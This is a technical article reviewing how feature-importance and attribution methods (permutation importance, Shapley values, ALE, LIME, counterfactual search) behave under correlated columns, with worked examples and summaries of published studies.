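Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on 2,000 rows with independent columns, and all three importance rankings matched the order of the columns' coefficients. They then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9 and changed nothing else. The linear model's ranking stayed correct, but x1 and x2 now ranked above x3, x4 and x5 in the forest and the network, even though all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked above x9, which has a larger one.

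Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance is again twice the variance of the column's contribution, regardless of how the columns are correlated. Correlation therefore does not distort permutation importance in a model that extrapolates correctly. The misleading rankings occur only when the columns are correlated and the model is flexible, which is very common.

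In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, increasing the number of rows to 5,000 removed the error at low correlations, but at high correlations the two columns still ranked too high.

A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The target is x1 plus a little noise, x2 is irrelevant, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.9. No training rows have high x1 and low x2, so each tree's prediction there is the average target of whatever training rows share the same leaf. Depending on the splits, those may be rows where both columns are high or rows where both are low. Averaging over many trees gives a prediction somewhere in between. So if shuffling x2 moves a row from (high, high) to (high, low), the forest's prediction drops, and x2 appears to matter.

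Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that their predictions agreed where there were rows and diverged in the corners without any. Any one network's predictions can swing up or down in those corners, and permutation importance includes the swings in its measure of how much the network relies on the column.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, run a cleaner test because the models they compare are equally accurate. The target in their simulation has separate, equal-variance contributions from x1, x2 and x3, plus an interaction between x1 and x2. The correlation between x2 and x3 is 0.9. They trained three kinds of model on 10,000 rows, and each explained about 97% of the variance, close to the theoretical maximum. The table shows the square roots of the permutation importances,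 with those in the top row calculated from the true function.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 |
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

The forest incorrectly ranks x3 above x2. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this error. But when Zhu and Apley tested the models on new rows with independent columns, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network.

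Networks are also unreliable when trained on little data. In another of their simulations, the target depends about equally on two nearly identical columns, x1 and x2. They ran the experiment 100 times, training each network on only 200 rows. In the worst run, a global score built from marginal Shapley values was 0.689 for x1 and 0.005 for x2, so an analyst who saw only that run would have concluded that the network ignores x2.

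That conclusion would have been wrong even about the network's behaviour on realistic rows. Zhu and Apley also computed a new importance score from the small local changes used in accumulated local effects. They linked the changes in neighbouring bins into curves, joining similar rows, and then took the variance of those curves. The scores for the two columns differed by at most 0.18 in all 100 runs, so every network was using both columns near the data.

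### Staying close to the data, and what that costs

Refit importance avoids the problem because both models predict only real rows. Conditional importance also avoids it if the replacement values are realistic. In the ten-column simulation, Hooker and Mentch found that these scores, and two hybrids that retrain the model on altered columns, ranked the columns in the same order for every model. They also ranked x1 and x2 lower when the correlation was high, because each column could stand in for the other.

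Zhu and Apley regard this lowering as no less harmful than extrapolation. Suppose a linear model gives x1 a weight of 1 and an independent column x3 a weight of 0.5, all columns have variance 1, and x1 has a correlation of 0.9 with some other column. The conditional importance of x1 is 0.38, as in model A, and that of x3 is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so x1 ranks lower despite having twice the weight. This ranking could mislead someone who later controls the correlated columns separately, because the correlation that made x1 replaceable would then be gone.

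A gap between permutation importance and refit importance does not by itself prove that a model extrapolates badly. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals with a random forest and found that temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low by refit importance. They warn that someone selecting columns by permutation importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year. The warning is fair for column selection, but a model that extrapolated perfectly would show the same kind of gap if another column contained most of the information in temperature.

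Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three replacements for free shuffling. The first builds on a suggestion by Fisher and colleagues:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, by giving each value the score that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the scores of the column under study from those of the other columns.
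3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the column's original units.

Fisher and colleagues' version has only the two middle steps and can produce values outside the column's range, such as a negative age. Converting back by rank prevents this. If the normal scores of all the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution (a "Gaussian copula"), the altered rows have the same distribution as real ones.

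The second replacement uses knockoffs, artificial columns built to have the same correlations with the rest of the table as the originals. The third calculates importance scores from the small steps used in ALE.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten columns. When the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, the true conditional importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. The first two replacements came close to this for the linear model and the neural network, and varied more for the forest. One of the ALE-based scores was far from the truth, and the other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5.

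This result is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. The simulated columns have a Gaussian copula, so the assumption behind the first two methods was guaranteed to hold. Treating conditional importance as the truth also assumes an answer to a question on which the two groups of researchers disagree. By that standard, free shuffling gives the linear model the wrong scores, even though the model extrapolates almost perfectly here. The ALE-based score that treated x1 like x3 failed the test because it matched the coefficients, which is what Zhu and Apley want from a score.

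Their results on a real table, the Boston Housing data with 506 rows and 13 columns, are more alarming. The most accurate of their three models, a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of columns, explained 92% of the variance on test rows. Freely shuffling ZN, a column about land zoned for large plots, raised its mean squared error by about 220, while the variance of all house values, measured in thousands of dollars, is only 84. With the first replacement, the error rose by 0.72.

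The Shapley values for this model were even stranger. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax column received a SHAP value of 448, so the other columns' values had to add up to about −465 to reach the right total. The calculation used predictions for altered versions of the house, and one of these predictions was about −1,000, or minus a million dollars. Such extreme predictions are possible because the model uses products of columns, whose weights only have to balance on combinations that occur in the data. On other combinations, large terms no longer cancel.

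The random forest trained on the same table was hardly affected. Its predictions are averages of observed house values, so they can't fall outside the range of those values. This bounds its errors on unrealistic rows, but the ten-column simulation showed that forests still aren't safe. The neural network was in between. Its two most important columns remained the top two, but free shuffling gave one of them about four times the importance that the first replacement did.

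The replacements also need care, because each depends on a model of how the columns are related. The first method and the knockoff method were supposed to measure the same thing, but for ZN in the linear regression, the first gave an importance of 0.72 and the knockoff method gave 54.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, model reviewers Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino tested the standard methods on a larger scale. They simulated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 columns, where the target was a weighted sum of the columns plus noise. The columns were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20 and a few pairs were much more strongly related, as in many credit and economic tables.

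They trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared the resulting rankings with the order of the true coefficients, using Spearman's rank correlation for the top ten columns, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times. With independent columns, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated columns, the medians mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs were negative. In many runs, one of the three most important columns dropped out of the top ten.

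Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. But they compared the ranking with the equation that generated the target, and a mismatch between the two can arise in two ways. The model may have learned a different function, which the explanation describes correctly, or the explanation may be wrong about a model that learned the right one.

Once the linear regression is fitted, correlation doesn't affect its permutation importances, partial dependence curves or marginal Shapley values. If the columns have the same spread, all three methods rank them in the order of the fitted coefficients, so any disagreement with the true order must come from the regression and not from the explanation method. The source of a disagreement is harder to identify with LIME, because its result also depends on its settings.

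The regression should also have been fairly accurate. With 50,000 rows, and a variance of 1 for both the noise and the columns, a coefficient's standard error is about 0.004 if its column is independent of the others. Even if the other columns predict 90% of its variance, the standard error is only 0.014. If a linear regression still ranked the columns badly, that would suggest very noisy targets, nearly equal coefficients or columns with different units, rather than a fault in the explanation.

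For the other three models, the errors can't be separated in this way. A forest may divide its splits among several correlated columns and predict just as well, and a faithful explanation of that forest will then differ from the coefficients. The forest may also extrapolate badly. Either could produce a low rank correlation.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against treating one model's ranking as a list of what drives the outcome, even when most correlations look mild. It is much weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models. Comparing only the top ten columns probably also lowered the numbers, because columns with similar coefficients swap places easily. This can't explain the whole drop, since the same restriction had little effect when the columns were independent.

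### How often the methods agree in practice

Christoph Molnar defends the everyday use of these methods in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*. The essay criticizes "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have settled exactly what it measures. It is easy to construct a case where a method misleads, but what matters to a practitioner is whether using it does more good than harm. Measuring that would take a representative sample of real applications, which nobody has.

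In Molnar's experience, partial dependence and ALE curves have seldom looked very different, even for correlated columns, and permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP have usually given a coherent picture of the same model. Molnar calls this evidence anecdotal.

Permutation importance, partial dependence and the usual version of SHAP all use the same sort of altered rows, so bad extrapolation can affect them together. In the example with four rules, permutation importance and marginal Shapley values agree perfectly for every rule, but both still depend on which rule the algorithm happened to find. Agreement between partial dependence and ALE is better evidence, because ALE moves each row only a short distance.

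Zhu and Apley found a fair amount of agreement between three importance measures on real data with correlated columns. They trained a neural network on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals, where month and temperature are strongly related, as are weekday, holiday and working day. Permutation importance, marginal Shapley values and their own ALE-based score all ranked hour of the day far ahead of the other columns and gave the same top four. The measures differed on the order of second to fourth places. Working day came second by permutation importance and the ALE-based score, but fourth by Shapley values.

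Molnar is probably right that the methods often agree, at least about the most important columns of an accurate model with plenty of data. But nobody should assume that they do, because the Boston regression was also accurate and its Shapley values were nonsense.

### Working with dependent columns

The first step is to find out which columns depend on which. A table of pairwise correlations helps, but it can miss dependence that involves several columns at once. If every pair among 50 columns has a correlation of 0.2, any one column explains only 4% of another's variance, but the other 49 together explain 18%. If two columns record separate fair coin tosses and a third records whether they differ, every pairwise correlation is zero, although any two columns determine the third. Training a flexible model to predict each column from all the others finds both kinds of dependence. These models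 also provide most of what is needed to calculate conditional importance.

Columns that belong together are easier to explain as a group. In the four-rule table, shuffling x1 and x2 together creates no mixed rows and raises the error by 0.5 for all four rules, so the group's importance no longer depends on which rule the algorithm found. Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping columns in credit models, with clusters such as socioeconomic status or credit behaviour, but warn that defining the groups can become a research task in itself.

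The group's score has to be calculated separately, because the single-column scores do not determine it. For example, if f = x1 + x2 is the correct model and both columns have variance 1, each column has a permutation importance of 2. The importance of the pair is 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9, but only 0.4 if it is −0.9, because the two contributions then mostly cancel.

It is best to choose the groups before looking at any scores, using subject knowledge or the dependence between columns, so that nobody can pick the grouping that gives the most pleasing result. Grouping doesn't remove dependence between groups. It also doesn't show which column within a group matters, though in the four-rule table this could not have been determined from the data anyway. If two columns are near-duplicates, such as a loan's amount and its monthly repayment when all loans have similar terms, the analyst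 can instead drop one and retrain, but must then read the remaining column as standing for both.

The next step is to compare a marginal score with a conditional one. If they are similar, unrealistic rows probably had little influence. If the marginal score is much higher, the column may have good substitutes, the model may be extrapolating badly, or both. A linear model gives a rough idea of the gap to expect from substitutes alone. In that model, conditional importance equals permutation importance times the share of the column's variance that the other columns can't predict. With a correlation of 0.9, it is therefore normal for the conditional score to fall to 19% of the marginal one. A much larger fall is a reason to look at the model's predictions.

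To check for extrapolation, Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of predictions on real rows next to the distribution on altered rows. In the Boston regression, shuffling ZN freely produced a long, heavy tail that disappeared when they restricted the shuffling. The plot takes almost no extra work, since the importance calculation has already produced the predictions. But it can only reveal extrapolation that leads to unusual predictions. It would miss the extrapolation in the four-rule table, where every prediction for a mixed row is an ordinary 0 or 1.

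Curves should show where the data end. Hooker and Mentch draw each individual curve as a solid line only where the column's value is within two standard deviations of the value expected from the rest of that row. In the table with a correlation of 0.9, a row with an x2 of 1 has an expected x1 of 0.9, so its curve for x1 would be solid from about 0.03 to 1.77 and broken elsewhere. In a real table, the analyst has to estimate these limits.

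Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the solid parts and presenting the result as a safer partial dependence curve, because the curve would also reflect the other columns' influence, as the plain average does. Adding an ALE curve is safer, and *TWICE* shows one for age and one for tenure alongside partial dependence.

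## Predicting what a change to a column would do

A Shapley value doesn't reliably predict what changing a column would do, though people often read it that way. The value can be positive when raising the column would not raise the prediction, and zero when the column matters. Both can happen even in a model with a single column, where correlation between columns can't be the cause.

For the model f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average prediction is 1/3. With only one column, the Shapley value is the prediction minus this average, or x² − 1/3.

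| x | Prediction | Shapley value | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.477 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.083 | 1 |
| 0.577 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.15 |

At x = 0.5 the Shapley value is negative, yet increasing x to 0.6 raises the prediction to 0.36. At x = 0.577 the Shapley value is zero, although the prediction is slightly more sensitive to x there than at 0.5.

The sign of a Shapley value can be misleading in a linear model too. Model A's prediction equals x1, so a row with an x1 of −2 has a Shapley value of −2. The value is negative only because the entry is below the average, and raising x1 still raises the prediction. If you know the average, you can recover the column's weight by dividing the Shapley value by the entry minus the average. This doesn't work for the curved model, where it gives −0.17 at x = 0.5 instead of the true slope of 1.

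### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no cleverer way of reading a single attribution would work either, if the model could be any member of a rich class. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: this is the efficiency axiom under another name, so the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
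- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions of single columns, each column gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method mostly used for neural networks. For each column, Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference row to the explained row, then multiplies that average by the change in the column's value between the two rows. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but do not prove one.

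They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions for one row and has to decide between two behaviours of the model as one column moves by up to a distance δ, for example whether the prediction rises or falls with it. Any decision rule is allowed, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the lowest probability, among all the models that rise, that the user answers "rises". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, among all the models that fall, that the user answers "falls". The theorem is

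specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already reaches 1.

This result requires the column to vary continuously around the row's entry and some of the reference data to lie more than δ away from it. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in either way near the entry and continue in straight pieces further out. Large enough neural networks built from the common "ReLU" units meet this last condition, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

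The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the row and get the same attribution. It is easy to do this by hand for a row with x = 0, a δ of 0.2, and reference data spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| | From −1 to 0.2 | From 0.2 to 1 | Average prediction | Shapley value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | x | Straight line from 0.2 down to −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Falling model | −x | Straight line from −0.2 down to −6 | −1 | 1 |

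Both models predict 0 at x = 0. We can choose the steepness of the outer piece to give any average prediction and so, by completeness, any attribution. Linearity extends this construction to models with more columns. Varying the steepness also gives models that are identical near the row but get different attributions.

The gradient, the slope of f at the row, isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can always separate sensitive models from insensitive ones if the change is small enough. For larger changes it can fail too, because the slope of f may change away from the row.

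Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio for survival. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof needs columns with more than a few possible values. But a yes-or-no column can also have a large effect and a Shapley value of zero, as a later example shows.

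### Tests on trained networks

A theorem about possible models leaves open how attributions do on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three standard sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test rows, and moved one column at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

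- Is the prediction higher on average when the column goes up than when it goes down? They call this the recourse task, since it is what a refused applicant would want to know.
- Does the prediction vary more than it does for 80% of columns? This is a test for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which a model ought to ignore.

They then tried to answer the first question from the sign and size of the attribution, and the second from its size alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, three simpler local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the row. On the images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, so the slope at a row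 still predicts the network's behavior fairly well some distance away.

The recourse experiment is good evidence against the common reading of a high attribution as a prediction that raising the column helps, but it doesn't show that attributions contain nothing useful. That reading would fail for a linear model too, because the attribution's sign flips for entries below the average. This could also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference row contained each column's minimum than when it contained the average. Hardly any entry lies below the minimum, so the sign rarely flips for that reason.

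### Worst cases, other evidence and trees

Specificity and sensitivity are both worst cases over a huge class of models, and training may never produce the awkward ones. Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average over a very simple family,

f(x) = a xⁿ − x,

where a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, n is fixed, and the explained row has x = 1. If x averages 0 in the reference data and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the attribution has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of these models and at most half.

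For instance, with n = 2 and a reference variance of 0.6, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the Shapley value is 0.4a − 1. When a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time, the prediction rises with x but the Shapley value is negative. Ignoring the Shapley value and always answering "falls" would be wrong 31% of the time.

That result is strong evidence against using the sign of a Shapley value to predict the effect of a change. But anyone who knew that the model belonged to this family could use the value to solve for a and compute the slope exactly, so how much a Shapley value tells users about changes depends heavily on what they already know about the model.

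The theorem also assumes that the attributions for one row are the only evidence, but an analyst usually has those for many rows. For f(x) = x², plotting the Shapley values against x gives the same parabola shifted down by 1/3, and its slope is easy to see.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the prediction alone left possible. If the class of models is complex enough, no finite number of marginal Shapley values is informative by this standard. However, the standard requires explanations to rule patterns out with certainty. The proof relies on functions that can do anything in tiny regions between the explained rows, and the paper leaves open whether many explanations could make such functions improbable. If a thousand points lay on a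 parabola, most analysts would reasonably conclude that the function follows the parabola between them too.

Forests and boosted trees need separate treatment. They are step functions, so a class of tree models doesn't contain the sloping pieces that Bilodeau and colleagues' proof requires, and their experiments included only neural networks. Günther and colleagues settle the matter for single trees:

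- If the tree can have any depth, marginal Shapley values are uninformative. A row's values depend only on the overall average and on predictions for rows that share at least one entry with it. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around every other data point and predict anything there without affecting the explanation.
- If the depth is at most K, they are informative, because the tree has at most 2^K different predictions to hand out.

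The second result is not very reassuring in practice. A sum of 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 3,000, so the limit exists but is extremely high. "Informative" is also a weak standard, since ruling out a single pattern is enough to meet it. The gradient, which did well on some of the tables, doesn't help here, because a sum of trees is a step function and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

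### Irrelevant columns with high scores

A column that guarantees the prediction by itself can have a Shapley value of zero, as in the earlier model with two independent yes-or-no columns. Critics who generalise this point using logic call a set of columns sufficient if fixing them at the row's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other columns contain. A column is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any column were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant column can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

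*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates this with a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The columns are honours status, urban or non-urban household, and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 4 if they are non-urban and study arts, 7 if they are urban and study arts, and 0 otherwise. A second model is the same except that it predicts 2 instead of 4 and 3 instead of 7.

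For an urban honours student in the sciences, with all combinations equally likely, the Shapley values are:

| Column | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honours status alone guarantees the prediction in both models, so the other two columns are irrelevant. Yet honours status has a value of zero in the first model. The ranking changes completely between the models because they make different predictions for non-honours arts students, who have little in common with the student in question.

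The article also checks every non-constant function of four yes-or-no columns. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant column gets a non-zero Shapley value for at least one row, and in more than half, an irrelevant column outranks a relevant one. Such examples are therefore common among possible functions, but they may not be common in trained models, since most of those functions are far more erratic than anything an analyst would fit to real data.

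Defenders of Shapley values can reply, as for the simpler model, that the values correctly divide the gap between the prediction and the average, which is 1.42 for the first college model. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, describes the problem as essentially a failure of the dummy axiom, the rule that irrelevant players get nothing. But Shapley values do satisfy that rule for the payout they use, the expected prediction. They fail it only if "irrelevant" means "plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction".

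Relevance also has weaknesses. A column is either relevant or not, however small its effect, so in f = x1 + 0.001 x2 both columns are relevant to the exact prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* treats predictions within a chosen tolerance as the same, but which columns are relevant then depends on the tolerance. A guarantee must also hold for every combination of entries, including ones that never occur.

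The critics are right, however, about predicting the effect of a change. Changing the student's field, household or both leaves the prediction at 1. Only changing honours status can alter it, yet that column has a Shapley value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that, in general, if one changes as few columns as possible to get a different prediction, none of those columns is irrelevant.

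*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* attributes the problem to the payout, so it keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected prediction with a payout based on sufficiency. In the simplest version, a set of columns has a payout of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Honours status then gets a Shapley value of 1, and the other columns get 0.

### Querying the model directly

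An analyst who can run the model can compute its response to a change directly instead of inferring it from an attribution. If f(x) = x², for example, changing x from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the output from 0.25 to 0.49, a difference of 0.24. An individual curve repeats this calculation over a range of values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many predictions it takes when several columns can change together. The calculation requires a limit on how fast predictions can change. In their example, they assume that the prediction moves by no more than the largest change in any column, and they want to know whether raising ten columns by up to 5% each can raise the prediction by 1%. They estimate that trying random combinations would take roughly 20,000 predictions to have a 90% chance of finding such an increase.

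That figure is too optimistic if the response occurs only in a corner, where all ten columns rise by nearly the full 5%, because random combinations land close enough to a corner about a thousand times less often. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per column can't miss a response of that size anywhere, but it takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 predictions. A single column needs only three predictions, so almost all of the computation comes from changing many columns at once.

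A tree model's predictions can jump at each split, so there is no limit on how fast they change. But when only one column varies, they change only at the thresholds the trees use for that column. One prediction between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, plus one beyond each end, therefore gives the exact individual curve.

Refused applicants usually want to know which change would get them accepted. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested attributions for this purpose on HELOC, a public dataset of applications for home-equity credit. In this study, a column is responsive if changing it alone, within realistic limits, can reverse the decision. With a logistic regression, 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations included no responsive columns.

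No explanation could have named a responsive column for every refused applicant, because only 41% of them could reverse the decision by changing one column. If the percentages cover all refused applicants, SHAP named a responsive column for 22.7%, out of a possible 41%. Versions of SHAP that accounted for the realistic limits on changes raised the 22.7% only to 29.7%. The paper's own score is calculated by trying the permitted changes to each column, so every column it highlights is responsive.

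If changing any single column doesn't alter the decision, the analyst has to search for a combination of changes. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes a solver that searches for the smallest change needed to alter a tree ensemble's decision. The user can fix columns that nobody can change, allow others to move in only one direction, and exclude rows that an outlier detector flags as too unusual. Such searches can take a very long time. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), the problem is computationally hard for ensembles and for most single models, with exceptions such as individual decision trees. Requiring plausible rows seems to make it hard as well.

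Most software therefore uses a quicker search that finds a nearby row with a different decision but can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues show that the guarantee matters because, if the row is the nearest one, every closer row must get the same decision as the applicant. Without the guarantee, the applicant learns the decision for only one row, and a slightly different row might still be refused. If the lender says that an income of 42,000 would be enough but hasn't checked 43,000, the applicant might be refused at 43,000.

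The usefulness of direct queries depends on the rows the analyst tries. Paying off a credit card changes the balance, the share of available credit in use and perhaps the number of open accounts, so altering the balance alone may force the model to extrapolate. The answers also apply only to the current model and don't show whether the change would make the applicant more likely to repay. Applicants usually can't run a bank's model, so the bank has to query it for them, using changes the applicants could actually make.

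## Checking an explanation against a known answer

A feature ranking or partial dependence curve summarises thousands of predictions, so it can be wrong without anyone noticing. The known answer used to check it must describe the model, not the process that generated the data. An analyst can test the explanation method on a model simple enough to read directly, try to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanation, or repeat the computation to see how much the result changes.

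### Explaining a model that can be read

The easiest test replaces the model with a formula. If the prediction is x1, the marginal Shapley value of x1 must equal x1 minus its average, and every other column must get zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes a mistake that such a test catches. For numerical targets, the standard LIME software stores its coefficients twice, once with the signs reversed, and the obvious way of reading them returns the reversed copy. The paper's code now runs LIME on a model that increases with one column and checks that the column's coefficient is positive.

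Testing an explanation method on a known formula doesn't show how well it works on a model trained on real data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used an explainable boosting machine to predict whether people in a US health survey of 442,067 respondents had ever had a heart attack. The model adds up curves for single columns and surfaces for pairs of columns, so anyone can read its contributions directly.

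Kendall's tau measured how closely the column rankings from two explanation methods each matched the model's own ranking. It is the share of column pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Explanation of the readable model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
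| LIME, at any sample size | about 0.63 | 81% |

The samples are probably the people whose predictions KernelSHAP explained, since the same scale also covers TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample sets of columns. If so, part of the improvement comes from averaging over more people. For example, a condition that affects one person in 25 appears only about once in a sample of 25.

The gap that remains at 500 samples could exist even if both rankings are correct, because the model lists the joint effect of two columns as a separate entry, while Shapley values divide it between them.

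LIME got about six of the top ten columns right. Its list had an overlap of 0.45 with the true one, measured as the number of shared columns divided by the number that appear in either list. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this score as getting roughly half of the columns wrong, which overstates the error.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared each method's estimated contributions to single predictions with the true ones, rather than comparing rankings. They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms. If a term combined several columns, they compared its contribution with the total credit those columns received. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, and every method did worse as the formulas gained columns and interactions.

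They also trained additive models on three real datasets and measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the estimated contributions are proportional to the true ones. SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95 and partial dependence's from 0.28 to 0.82.

Some of these results follow from what was chosen as the right answer. When a model is a sum of one-column terms, marginal Shapley values equal the true contributions by definition, once the averages are added back. Partial dependence also recovers such terms up to a constant, so its large errors may come from the constants. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that the conditional version, computed with the package shapr, did worse than the marginal one. But conditional values measure something different, so they can differ from the true contributions even when computed perfectly. For model A and the row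 (2, 1), the true contributions are (2, 0), and perfectly computed conditional values of (1.55, 0.45) would have an error of 0.04.

### Leakage in the heart-attack models

An explanation can pass all these tests even if the model is useless for its purpose. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on the survey, from logistic regression to tabular foundation models. All scored about 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than to a randomly chosen person who hasn't. Earlier studies of the survey had reported similar scores.

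Of the 39 columns, one recorded a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and another recorded a chest CT scan. Doctors often make such diagnoses and order such scans because of a heart attack. Dropping both columns and retraining lowered the score of each of the ten models by about 0.05, to between 0.840 and 0.844. This drop is the refit importance of the two columns as a group.

A faithful explanation of the original models would correctly give these columns credit. A surprisingly high score is a good reason to check when the value was recorded, but the score can't distinguish leakage from a legitimate predictor. The loss of 0.05 isn't an exact measure of leakage. Angina can also come before a heart attack, and asking whether someone has ever had it doesn't show which came first. Some of the remaining columns, such as the time since the last check-up, may also leak information.

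### Rebuilding the predictions

Most models have no readable contributions to compare with, but their predictions are always available. Selbæk and Hammer test whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce them:

1. Compute a curve for each column on the training rows and centre it on zero.
2. For each held-out row, read the height of every curve at that row's values.
3. Add these heights to the average prediction.
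4. Compute R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that these sums reproduce.

SHAP and LIME produce attributions for single rows, so Selbæk and Hammer turned these into curves by averaging each column's attributions within 20 bins. They applied the test to four kinds of model on 13 real tables. They also tried fitting a weight to each curve before adding up the curves.

| Method | R², curves added as they are | R², fitted weights |
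|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Shuffling the heights along each curve pushed every method's score below zero, which is worse than predicting the average for every row. The score therefore depends on the shapes of the curves. The fitted weights removed most of the differences between methods, which means that many of the curves had a useful shape but the wrong scale.

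A low score can also come from interactions in the model. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the columns are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible sum of one-column curves, so any remaining error is due to interactions. For f = x1 + x2 + x1 · x2, with independent columns that have mean 0 and variance 1, the best R² such a sum can reach is two thirds.

Dependence between columns changed how the methods ranked. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five simulated designs with independent columns, by 0.005 on average. On the real tables, it scored higher on 12 of 13, by 0.096 on average. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that dependence between columns affects how much an explanation can convey more than the choice of method does.

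The function f = x1 · x2 shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the R² for normally distributed columns with mean 0 and variance 1, when the curves are added as they are:

| Correlation | Partial dependence | ALE | SHAP, marginal | Best possible sum of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

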